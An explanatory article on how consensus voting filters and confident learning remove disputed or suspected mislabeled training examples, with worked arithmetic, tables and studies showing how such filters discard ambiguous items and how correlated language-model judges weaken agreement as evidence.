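# Consensus filtering and the loss of ambiguous training examples

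## What a split vote can mean

Many of the examples used to train machine-learning models carry a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. People write some of the labels, and other models write many of the rest, often along with the examples themselves. Paid annotators misread instructions or click the wrong button. Language models invent facts and attach wrong labels, which is why *BARRED* (2026), a method for training safety classifiers on synthetic data, checks every generated example. A model trained on wrong labels can learn the mistakes, so builders of training sets usually filter the examples, which means checking them before training and discarding some.

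A common way to check training examples is to have several evaluators vote on each one. The evaluators may be people, language models acting as judges, or repeated samples from a single model. The builder sets a threshold for how many votes must agree and discards any example that falls short. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes such a filter for safety data. Several language models independently classify each item as "safe" or "unsafe", and the filter removes any item without majority agreement.

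A consensus filter keeps a training example only if enough evaluators, samples or models agree on it. The strictest version, a unanimity filter, requires every vote to agree and can discard a lot of data. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a single language-model judge passed 16,147 generated examples, but only 6,438 remained when three judges had to be unanimous.

The other 9,709 had a split vote, meaning that the votes fell short of the filter's threshold. The vote count alone does not show why the evaluators disagreed. A three-to-two vote can result from a mistake, a question on which reasonable people disagree, or a hard problem that has one right answer.

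### Three votes against two

A split vote can mean that the majority made a mistake. In natural language inference, a standard language-understanding task, an annotator reads a short description and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair from SNLI, a large public collection of such pairs, the description has a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence says she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose "follows" and two chose "neither", so SNLI labels the pair "follows". For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) gave the pair to 100 new annotators, screened with easy test questions, and 93 chose "neither". The two original dissenters were right, because headphones can be silent or play an audiobook.

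*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an annotation error as a label that someone gives for an invalid reason. Votes don't record reasons, so the study had four annotators explain each label they gave. At least a month later, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without names attached. In one example, a description puts the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and a second sentence says they cost as much as $5. One annotator had labeled this "follows", with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but rejected that explanation on the second reading.

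Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to list and explain ethnic slurs for a lesson on hate speech. Five reviewers must decide whether the chatbot should answer under a policy that forbids offensive language, and they vote three to two in favor. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) points out that a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting it for educational purposes is a violation. None of the five reviewers has made a mistake. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for this situation, in which people give the same item different labels for valid reasons.

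Trained annotators disagree on material like this. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,275 prompts as safe or harmful. Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had picked prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to label, so the figure applies to difficult requests, not to safety labelling in general.

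The maths problem comes from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers. It gives the edge lengths of a tetrahedron and asks how far a certain interior point lies from the faces. It has only one correct answer. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports that a language model solved this problem, number 14 on the first exam paper, in 13 of 32 attempts. At that rate, the likeliest result of five attempts is two right answers and three wrong ones. If the three wrong answers are the same, the vote is 3 to 2 for a wrong number. The model solved number 14 on the second exam paper in 18 of 32 attempts, so a 3 to 2 split in favour of the right number is about as likely there. Both problems are clear-cut, but the model cannot solve either reliably.

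Collecting more votes affects these cases differently. On the headphones pair, a larger and more careful panel nearly agreed. In another pair that Nie and colleagues tested, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the second has the person "falling to safety". The original vote on this pair was also 3 to 2 for "follows", but a hundred new votes split 50 to 50 because the description never mentions whether there was any danger to escape.

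Drawing more samples from one model doesn't help when its most likely answer is wrong, because that answer becomes more likely to win the vote. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect on 198 graduate-level science questions with two small language models. Going from a single sample to a vote over 64 lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly because it improved a lot on a minority of questions. For a hard problem, the useful remedy is a better solver or a way to check the answer.

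A 3 to 2 majority among annotators can be wrong. Nie and colleagues relabelled pairs on which exactly three of five annotators had agreed, 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from a related collection, MNLI. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Not every change means the original label was wrong, because when an item truly divides people, the majority can differ from one panel to the next.

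Mistakes and reasonable disagreement can also occur in the same item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew 500 items from the relabelled MNLI pairs. On 188 of them, at least one annotator later rejected a label and explanation they had given themselves. After those rejections, the items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each. A filter that drops all 500 removes the mistakes, but also a good deal of reasonable disagreement.

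Oesterling and colleagues recommend a different response to each cause of disagreement: better training and quality control where annotators have misunderstood the task, clearer wording where the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation where people hold different values. They argue that majority voting treats all three causes alike. Many annotators in their data misunderstood the task in the same way. They were asked to rate the safety of a chatbot's reply, but some rated the whole conversation and marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Shared errors like this do not cancel out in a vote as random errors do.

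### Uncertainty in the item and in the model

Readers would stay uncertain about the parachute pair however much they knew about parachutes, because the description leaves out the fact that would settle the matter. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the item itself; the textbook example is the roll of a fair die. The tetrahedron problem has a fixed answer, so a solver who is uncertain about it lacks knowledge. Uncertainty of this kind, called epistemic, lies in the model and shrinks as the model improves.

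*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) applies the distinction to annotation by treating every label as a measurement. If reliable and confident annotators still disagree, the disagreement points to uncertainty in the item. An unreliable annotator adds measurement noise, such as the misread five cents.

Models can agree on items that divide people, so a builder who uses disagreement between models as a stand-in for human disagreement may miss many ambiguous items. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about 50 people. All eight models chose the same class for 78% of the pictures that people disagreed about. That figure is inflated because a single dissenter was enough to make a picture count as disputed, and most of the disputes were slight.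 But people disagree far more on FER+, a set of faces with up to ten emotion labels each, and the models were still unanimous on 46% of the disputed faces. The models had trained on single labels, which don't record whether people disagreed.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated item uncertainty and model uncertainty separately for the same sort of faces. The item estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering. But the model estimate reached 0.59, so the two are hard to separate in practice. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) notes that earlier studies also conflict. The choice of voters therefore matters, because a filter that polls models can keep many items that divide people and can discard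 problems on which every competent person would agree.

Most training sets store only the winning answer for each example, so they can't record item uncertainty. A soft label is a training target that records the share of votes for each answer, such as half "follows" and half "neither" for the parachute pair. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025) argue in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* that these shares often reflect ambiguity in the item rather than simple annotator error.

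A model's calibration reflects what it has learned about doubt. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often the outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are right. A 99% probability on "follows" for the parachute pair is far too high as a forecast of what people will answer.

### Cleaning or distortion

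Defenders of consensus filters see a split vote mainly as a warning of a bad label, and they prefer a smaller dataset they can trust. Critics say the filters distort the data by removing cases that are hard to judge, which makes it seem as if every question has an obvious answer.

Filters do catch bad examples. In *DKL* (2026), a method for teaching language models new knowledge, a single automatic judge removed about 71% of the question-and-answer pairs that people had found ill-formed. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds synthetic comparisons for testing automatic graders of AI agents, filtering raised the share of labels that matched the majority of human annotators from 73.3% to 84.6%. But people also endorsed the labels of eight out of ten pairs that the second of its two filters had rejected. The sample is tiny, but the rejected pairs look about as sound as those that were kept, which suggests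 that most of the bad pairs were already gone when the second filter ran.

The case against filtering therefore depends largely on which examples are discarded, and on whether anyone can separate errors from reasonable disagreement for less than the cost of 100 votes per item. Critics have little to complain about if the discarded examples are mostly errors, but if they are mostly reasonable disagreement or hard problems, the filter is throwing away correct information.

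Damage to the trained model may not show up in its accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, particularly if the test set has gone through the same filter. An out-of-distribution test uses independently collected data that differs in kind from the training data. Plank cites evidence that training on examples that are ambiguous to a model improves results on such tests. Those are not necessarily the examples that divide people, so extending the finding to them needs separate evidence. Calibration is a separate matter, since a model can pick the right answer more often while its confidence still doesn't match how often it is right.

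Safety training includes borderline requests, such as the teacher's question about slurs, where informed people disagree about whether or how far a model should help. If a filter removes them, the model trains only on clear cases and has to extrapolate to the rest, with no guarantee that it will find a sensible middle course. Filters may also remove comparisons that split raters from the data used to train a reward model, which scores responses. Those scores steer the further training of another model, so the effect may spread.

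When a model supplies its own training answers, the vote determines which answer it trains on. Self-consistency means sampling many answers from one model and taking the most frequent. When used for training, that answer is called a pseudo-label, a model-produced label that is treated as correct. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 answers per problem from each of three models on 150 competition problems. The most frequent answer was right 78.4% of the time. The rest were false majorities, in which the most frequent answer was wrong, and in 43% of those cases the right answer was among the 16. A stricter threshold would keep some false majorities out of training, but it would also discard problems that the model solves only occasionally. It is still disputed whether those are the problems the model most needs to practise.

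## How voting filters choose what to keep

Raising the threshold of a consensus filter removes far more of the disputed items than of the clear ones, whether the votes come from a panel of judges or from repeated samples of one model.

### A panel of judges

Merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify can ask its AI assistant to find groups of customers, but some requests are impossible. For example, Shopify doesn't record occupations, so if a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the model would write a query that matched nobody. The company wanted the model to refuse such requests, but its training data consisted of tens of thousands of successful queries and no refusals. It therefore had people label about 600 ordinary requests and 602 that the model should refuse. When it merged these examples with the original data, similar requests had opposite labels.

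Shopify resolved the conflicts with a panel of four language models. It first showed each judge some of the human-labeled examples, so that it would apply the annotators' idea of an impossible request rather than its own guesses about Shopify's data. Each judge then independently gave a verdict on each request, with reasons. The pipeline accepted a label only if all four verdicts matched and the reasons were consistent. It dropped the other requests, because Shopify would rather lose a valid example of a refusal than teach the model to turn down a legitimate customer.

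Ambiguous requests can pass this filter because "ambiguous" is one of the categories the judges can choose. The filter keeps a request that all four judges call ambiguous but drops one that two call ambiguous and two call impossible. The model trained on the curated data scored 0.798 on Shopify's evaluation, against 0.762 for a model trained on the simple merger. That comparison covers the whole curation process, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from requiring unanimity.

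### Repeated samples from one model

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. For each problem, they took a vote over the final answers of 40 worked solutions, expecting correct solutions to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits problems with a short final answer.

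Wang and colleagues used the vote to answer questions, but builders of training data can also use it to decide which problems to keep. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes a filter that generates eight solutions per problem and drops the problem if the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes. This was one of several final-stage filters that together discarded about 97% of 29 million problems.

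*SAND-Math* (2025), a method for generating difficult math questions, keeps a question only if every sampled solution ends in the same answer, on the assumption that such a question is probably well posed. This left 17,578 of 23,437 questions. For each of them, the method picks one of the solutions at random as the training example.

Voting can also check the answer supplied with a problem. For *Magistral* (2025), a reasoning model, Mistral sampled 16 solutions per problem and removed the problem if most of them shared an answer that contradicted the supplied one. This rule treats the model's majority answer as more reliable than the answer key, so a weak model that makes the same mistake every time would remove sound problems. Mistral therefore used a stronger model that had already been trained on such problems.

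The threshold matters a great deal for hard problems. One model solved the tetrahedron problem in 13 of 32 attempts. At that rate, if the model made eight attempts, the right answer would get at least half the votes, enough to pass Yandex's rule, about 42% of the time. All eight attempts would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose that k judges vote independently on an item with two possible labels, and that each judge picks the first label with probability p. The chance that all k pick the first label is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. The chance that they all pick the second is (1 − p)^k. A unanimity filter keeps the item in either case, so the item survives with probability

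p^k + (1 − p)^k.

If five judges independently choose between two labels, and each picks the first with probability p, they all agree with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. A filter that requires a unanimous vote therefore keeps about 77% of items when p is 0.95, but only 8.8% when p is 0.6. Even when each judge is equally likely to pick either label, about 6% of items survive.

A four-of-five rule also keeps items with a single dissenter. Any of the five judges can be the dissenter, so the survival rate rises by 5p^4(1 − p) + 5p(1 − p)^4. About 98% of items with p = 0.95 now survive, and 42% of those with p = 0.6. The disputed items are almost five times as likely to survive as under a unanimous rule.

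The effect on a whole dataset depends on its mix of clear and borderline items. For example, if a pool has 800 clear items with p = 0.97 and 200 borderline ones with p = 0.6, each rule below leaves a different pool.

| Rule | Clear items kept | Borderline items kept | Borderline share of the remaining pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 4 of 5 | 793 | 85 | 9.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 730 | 56 | 7.1% |
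| 5 of 5 | 687 | 18 | 2.5% |

With five votes and two possible labels, a simple majority rule keeps every example, because one label always gets at least three votes. Requiring all five votes to agree reduces the share of borderline examples in the kept data from 20% to about 2.5%.

The figure of 0.97 for clear items is realistic. In *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026), a study of synthetic dialogue, three language models checked conversations against a list of rules. When the score for a rule was high, all three accepted it in 91% of cases, the rate expected from independent judges with p = 0.97. When the score was very low, all three rejected it in 96% of cases. Most of the disagreement was on scores in between.

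In this pool, a single judge would mislabel about 24 of the 800 clear items, whereas five independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong label. But requiring unanimity also discards 113 clear items, because a mistake by any one of the five judges is enough to remove an item. These make up more than a third of the 295 discarded items, so a builder can't assume that every discarded item is ambiguous.

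In *SynthAVE* (2026), a method for labeling product attributes in online shops, an expert checked 400 labels that had won a majority vote among language models. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels and 12 of the 300 with a split vote. A unanimity filter would have removed those 12 mistakes, along with 288 labels that the expert did not overturn.

The 18 borderline items that the filter keeps from the imaginary pool look as settled as the clear ones. About 16 have the label that judges choose 60% of the time, and two have the other. A model trained on them can learn to be too confident.

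### When judges share their mistakes

The survival formula assumes independent votes. Repeated samples from one model are independent because each is drawn separately, but p is then the model's chance of giving a particular answer, right or wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all five of five samples will agree on it 77% of the time. The vote therefore measures how consistent the model is rather than whether it is correct, which is also a concern when reinforcement learning rewards majority answers.

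Judges on a panel are separate models, but they often make the same mistakes. Suppose the five judges always cast the same vote on a random 40% of the items in the imaginary pool and vote independently on the rest. Requiring unanimity now keeps 91 of the 200 borderline items instead of 18, and 732 of the 800 clear ones, so borderline items make up 11% of the remaining pool. The filter discards fewer items, but agreement is a weaker check on the labels. About 10 of the surviving clear items have a wrong label that all five judges chose, and most of the surviving borderline labels are in effect one judge's opinion.

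Real panels show correlations of about this size. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 of the MNLI sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues had given to 100 annotators each. He counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the human majority, and converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

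Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would count as at most about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges were wrong together partly because they shared a tendency to choose "contradicts", which accounted for 51% of the errors on these pairs but was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole set. When judges share a bias like this, their agreement partly reflects that bias.

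The panel of nine judges was unanimous on 319 pairs and matched the human majority on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have unanimously disagreed with the majority on about 0.02% of such pairs, but the panel did so on 9.1%. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel matched the majority on only 63.1% of the pairs where any judge dissented. Some of the panel's errors are debatable, since people disagree about many of these pairs. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

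Using judges from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5.

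A majority of the three strong judges was still right more often, on 93% of the pairs compared with about 70% for a majority of the five small models. The number of effective votes indicates how much confidence agreement should add, but someone building a panel also needs to know how accurate the judges are.

Hossain and colleagues also found that a group of judges with similar errors can decide a vote. The ten-judge panel chose the wrong response in 319 cases, and in 104 of them, removing one such group reversed the majority. A filter that only counts votes would treat those judges' votes as independent.

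### Thresholds in practice

Voting filters often remove a large share of a safety dataset. For *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) collected about 563,000 exchanges in which someone tried to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot, and had seven automatic judges label each reply as harmful or safe. They kept a reply if no judge called it harmful or if at least five did. This discarded 45.4% of the data and left about 307,000 exchanges. Agreement among the judges rose from a kappa of 0.23 to about 0.81, but some rise was inevitable because the filter removed replies on which they disagreed.

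This rule keeps a reply as "harmful" if at least five of seven judges vote that way, but keeps it as "safe" only if all seven do. If the judges voted independently and each was equally likely to choose either label, the reply would have a 23% chance of being kept as "harmful" and a 0.8% chance of being kept as "safe". A filter like this can therefore skew the labels of disputed replies toward "harmful" as well as reduce their number.

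Hossain and colleagues applied a milder threshold to preference pairs, requiring at least 75% of their ten judges to agree, and kept 969 of 2,000 pairs. A filter can therefore discard about half the data without requiring unanimity, at least when the judges are weak or the comparisons are close.

Each judge added to a unanimity filter tends to remove a smaller share of examples than the one before, because the remaining examples are increasingly those that any judge would pass. In *Learning What to Fail On*, the second judge removed 42% of the 16,147 generated examples, leaving 9,312, and the third removed 31% of those.

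A builder can keep the items that split the vote. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a panel of three models from different companies that must agree on whether an item is safe and, if it isn't, on which kinds of harm it involves. The panel settled 20,133 items this way, and expert judges gave the rest their final labels. The training set for *DT-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier, includes items with two-to-one votes, labeled "Borderline".

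*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for moderating images and text, removes images that its labelers disagree on but keeps disputed text and labels it as intermediate. Two models label each image, and the pipeline discards the image if their labels differ. Three judges vote on each written request and response, and their votes place it on a five-level scale. Unanimous votes place the text at the "safe" or "unsafe" end, and split votes place it in one of the three levels between them.

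### Consensus and single judges on preference data

Preference data consist of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. In *From Individual to Common*, a paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Yin and Shi (2026) tested whether consensus improves these labels. They wrote 10,000 open-ended prompts with the help of a language model and had GPT-4o answer each one twice. Both answers were usually good, so choosing between them was largely a matter of taste, such as whether to prefer detail or brevity.

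The judges disagreed on more than 30% of the pairs. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, agreed on about 6,300 of the 10,000 new pairs, or about 63%. Reward models agree about 80% to 90% of the time on older datasets, where one response is often plainly worse. Yin and Shi then trained copies of a small language model on different versions of the data and averaged each copy's scores on two chat benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 42.60.

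| Training data | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which both judges agree | about 6,300 | 55.86 |
| Skywork-Reward's labels, cut to the same size | about 6,300 | 52.13 |
| ArmoRM's labels, cut to the same size | about 6,300 | 51.95 |
| Skywork-Reward's labels on every pair | 10,000 | 56.40 |
| ArmoRM's labels on every pair | 10,000 | 54.65 |
| Agreed pairs, with random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 54.62 |

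At equal size, training on the agreed pairs gave scores almost four points higher than training on either judge's own selection. This is good evidence that consensus selects more useful pairs, which matters most when a builder can train on only a limited number. The advantage disappears when the builder can use the whole set. Skywork-Reward's labels on all 10,000 pairs did slightly better than the consensus subset, and ArmoRM's did slightly worse. One of the benchmarks has only 500 prompts, so gaps of about a point mean little.

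The last row of the table helps show what the disputed pairs contribute. Replacing Skywork-Reward's preferences on these pairs with coin flips lowered performance by 1.8 points, so those preferences probably held some information. Replacing ArmoRM's barely lowered it. Yin and Shi conclude that individual preferences carry a real but weak signal. They did not ask people to judge the disputed pairs, so the experiment can't show whether the two reward models' preferences differed systematically or were partly random.

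Requiring more judges to agree made the results worse. Adding a third judge reduced the data to 4,000 pairs, and a fourth reduced it to 3,000. The score on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, fell from 52.21 to 50.79 and then to 46.70, most likely because there was too little data. With Skywork-Reward's labels alone, the score was 39.88 for 2,000 pairs and 47.15 for 6,000, so the 3,000 pairs that all four judges agreed on were probably still better than average.

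Some builders select for variation instead. *CROWDSELECT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reward-model scores for 19 language models' answers to each of 100,000 instructions. One of its methods selects the instructions on which those scores vary most and trains a model on the best answer to each. This beat random selection in all eight comparisons, across four small models and two benchmarks. But the scores vary with how well each model answered, and an instruction can separate strong models from weak ones without being ambiguous.

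## How confident learning finds and removes suspected label errors

A voting filter needs several labels per example, but many datasets store only one. Confident learning instead trains a model on the dataset and compares each label with the model's prediction. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. The method is in effect a consensus filter with two voters, the given label and the model, but in its standard form the prediction can override a label only when the model's confidence is high enough.

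### From predictions to pruning

A model may memorize the wrong labels it trains on, so confident learning uses only out-of-sample predictions, which are for examples the model was not trained on. To get them, the builder splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, predicts the labels of the fourth, and repeats this until every example has a prediction. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, one per class. The probability the model assigns to an example's given label is called the example's self-confidence.

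The method then sets a threshold for each class j:

t_j = average self-confidence of the examples labeled j.

Models tend to be surer of some classes than of others, and separate thresholds correct for this.

The method then builds a table of counts called the confident joint. Its rows are the given labels and its columns are the method's guesses at the true ones. An example labeled i goes into row i, column j if the model's probability for j is at least t_j. If an example reaches several thresholds, it goes into the column for the most probable of those classes, and if it reaches none, it is left out. Examples on the diagonal have labels that look right, and those off the diagonal are suspected errors.

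Because the table omits some examples, the method scales each row up to the number of examples that carry that label, then divides by the size of the dataset:

Q(i, j) = [C(i, j) / sum of row i] × (number labeled i) / (total number).

Here C(i, j) is the count in the confident joint, and Q(i, j) estimates the share of examples in the dataset whose given label is i and whose true label is j.

Northcutt and colleagues compare five rules for choosing what to remove. The simplest drops every example whose most probable class differs from its label. Their default drops only the suspected errors in the confident joint. "Prune by class" uses Q to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong and removes that many examples, starting with the lowest self-confidence. "Prune by noise rate" does the same for each pair of classes, starting with the examples whose predicted probability for the other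 class most exceeds that for their given label. The fifth rule removes only the examples that both pruning methods would remove.

Finally, the builder trains a new model on what is left. Pruning can take more from one true class than from another, so each remaining example of class i gets the weight

(estimated share truly in class i) / Q(i, i).

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has ten requests to a chatbot, five labeled "safe" and five labeled "unsafe", and a model gives these out-of-sample probabilities.

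| Request | Given label | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for lentil soup | safe | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Help with a cover letter | safe | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The teacher's question about slurs | safe | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| How to kill a child process in Linux | safe | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| How to build a pipe bomb | safe | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Five plainly harmful requests | unsafe | 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.80 |

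The pipe bomb example is mislabeled. The Linux question is labeled correctly because it is about stopping a computer program, but its wording is unusual for a safe request. The question about slurs is the borderline case.

The threshold for "safe" is the average of 0.97, 0.95, 0.48, 0.25 and 0.05, which is 0.54. The threshold for "unsafe" is 0.90. The confident joint therefore counts the soup and the cover letter as truly safe, and the pipe bomb and three of the harmful requests as truly unsafe. The other four requests reach neither threshold.

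Of the three counted requests labeled "safe", one looks wrong. Scaled up to all five, that makes 1.67 estimated errors, which rounds to a quota of two. The rules then give different results:

| Rule | Slurs | Linux | Pipe bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop if the most probable class differs | removed | removed | removed |
| Drop suspected errors in the confident joint | kept | kept | removed |
| Prune by class or by noise rate | kept | removed | removed |

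No rule removes any of the five harmful requests. With two classes, the last two rules always agree, so the combined rule gives the same result.

The default rule does well here. The quota removes a correct label because the estimate is scaled as if the uncounted requests contained errors at the same rate as the counted ones. An ambiguous item can therefore cause another item to be removed. Without the question about slurs, the estimate would fall to 1.33 errors, the quota would round to one, and the Linux question would be kept.

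The reweighting also uses the estimate, which puts 6.67 of the ten requests in the unsafe class, five of them correctly labeled. Each remaining unsafe request therefore gets a weight of 6.67/5, or 1.33, and the safe ones keep a weight of 1.

Northcutt and colleagues point out that an example with nearly equal probabilities for every class is not counted, which is why the default rule doesn't flag the question about slurs. But this depends on the other examples, because each threshold is the average self-confidence of the examples with that label. The thresholds therefore protect ambiguous examples least where ambiguity is common. If the requests labeled "unsafe" were mostly borderline too, with an average self-confidence of 0.50, the model's 0.52 would be enough to mark the question as an error.

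### One true label and one error rate per class

The method makes two assumptions that don't hold for ambiguous items. The first is that every example has one true label, even if nobody has recorded it. The teacher's question has no true label until someone decides whether the policy covers quotation. Moving it to "unsafe" would mean using a model's prediction to settle that policy question.

The second assumption is that label noise is class-conditional: the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and on nothing else about the item. In symbols,

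p(given label | true label, item) = p(given label | true label).

Northcutt and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a leopard, which people are more likely to mislabel as a jaguar than as a bathtub. That is true, but the assumption also implies that a sharp photograph of a leopard is as likely to get the wrong label as a blurred one. Noise is item-dependent when the chance of a wrong label differs from item to item. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) treats item-dependent noise as the most general case, with class-conditional noise and completely random noise as simpler ones. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), researchers often assume the simpler kinds because they understand little about how real annotation errors arise.

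Human votes don't fit the class-conditional assumption. If it held, annotators would split in the same proportions on every sentence pair in a true class, apart from chance. But Nie and colleagues' annotators were nearly unanimous on the headphones pair and split evenly on the parachute pair. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) proposes a measure of this variation within a class, which is zero when the noise is class-conditional.

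Northcutt and colleagues also rely on the assumption in their proofs. In the ideal case, a model gives every example of a true class the same probabilities, which match the rates at which annotators use each label for that class. If the correct label is also always the most likely one, the confident joint finds every error exactly. Another theorem allows the model's probabilities to be wrong for individual examples, as long as the errors don't move a probability across a threshold. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog is labeled "fox". The ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the model's probability can be up to 0.1 too low before the method misses the mistake.

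Any difference between the model's predictions for two pictures of dogs thus counts as the model's error. But for an ambiguous item, a probability near one half may be correct, in which case a better model would still predict it. The proofs don't cover such items, so experiments are needed to show how the method treats them.

### The original results

Northcutt and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They treated the existing labels as correct and randomly switched some, at a fixed rate for each pair of classes. When 20% of the labels were wrong, ordinary training reached 78.4% accuracy on the untouched test set. Removing the suspected errors before training raised this to 91.1%, compared with 87.8% for the best of seven rival methods. When 40% were wrong, removal raised accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%.

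These were large gains in 2019, but the researchers had created the errors by the same process that the method assumes. At 20% noise, the filter caught 86% of the wrong labels, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct. On 50,000 pictures, that means discarding roughly 4,200 correct examples to remove 8,600 wrong ones. Test accuracy still rose, so the filtering was worthwhile when so many labels were wrong.

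ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was a more realistic test because its label errors were already there. Removing the flagged images cut the training set by about 10% and moderately improved accuracy. It also beat removing the same number of images at random in nearly all comparisons. The researchers checked 500 flagged images by hand and found a real issue with 58% of them.

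Not all of the suspected label errors were annotation mistakes. Some images showed several objects, and some classes overlapped. The method marked 539 images labeled "tub" as bathtubs, but a bathtub is a tub, so the original label was reasonable.

For a third test, on Amazon product reviews, the researchers removed all two-star and four-star reviews. These are hard to tell from one-star and five-star reviews, and including them could have inflated the error counts and made the method look better than it was. The precaution was reasonable, but it means the test doesn't measure how the method handles the most ambiguous ratings. The filter had trouble with sarcasm in the remaining reviews. It flagged a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" because the simple model behind it classified it as praise. Like the Linux question, the review had a correct label and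 unusual wording.

### Correct examples that confuse the model

*Learning with Confident Examples* (Northcutt, Wu and Chuang, 2017) introduced Rank Pruning, the two-class method from which confident learning developed. Rank Pruning sets a threshold from the average prediction for each label, estimates the error rates, and removes that share of each class, starting with the examples whose labels have the lowest predicted probabilities. It then reweights the remaining examples.

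The 2017 Rank Pruning paper proves that, given enough data, the estimated error rates can be too high but never too low when the two classes overlap or the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The model is less confident on harder problems, such as telling cats from other animals and vehicles, so Rank Pruning removes more examples. The paper notes that the method "may remove correctly labeled examples" that confuse the classifier, which then learns only from the confident examples of each class.

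The researchers saw this happen on CIFAR-10 with logistic regression, a model too simple for the task. They still considered the approach sound when many labels are wrong, arguing that a model can learn the true pattern from examples far from the boundary between two classes. That argument is much weaker for a dataset with few errors and many borderline cases, because the examples near the boundary are mostly labeled correctly.

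Better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* that hard examples and mislabeled ones are very difficult to tell apart. Both have low self-confidence, and these filters rely mostly on that measure.

### Tests on labels from real datasets

Real label errors have been harder to find than artificial ones. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) had each method flag as many examples as the dataset had errors, then measured the share of errors it missed. The table gives their results for the default rule of confident learning. CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 images, each relabeled by three people.

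| Dataset | Source of errors | Labels that are wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random switches | 20% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | random switches | 50% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10N | people, majority label | 9% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10N | people, a wrong label if anyone gave one | 40% | 27.8% |
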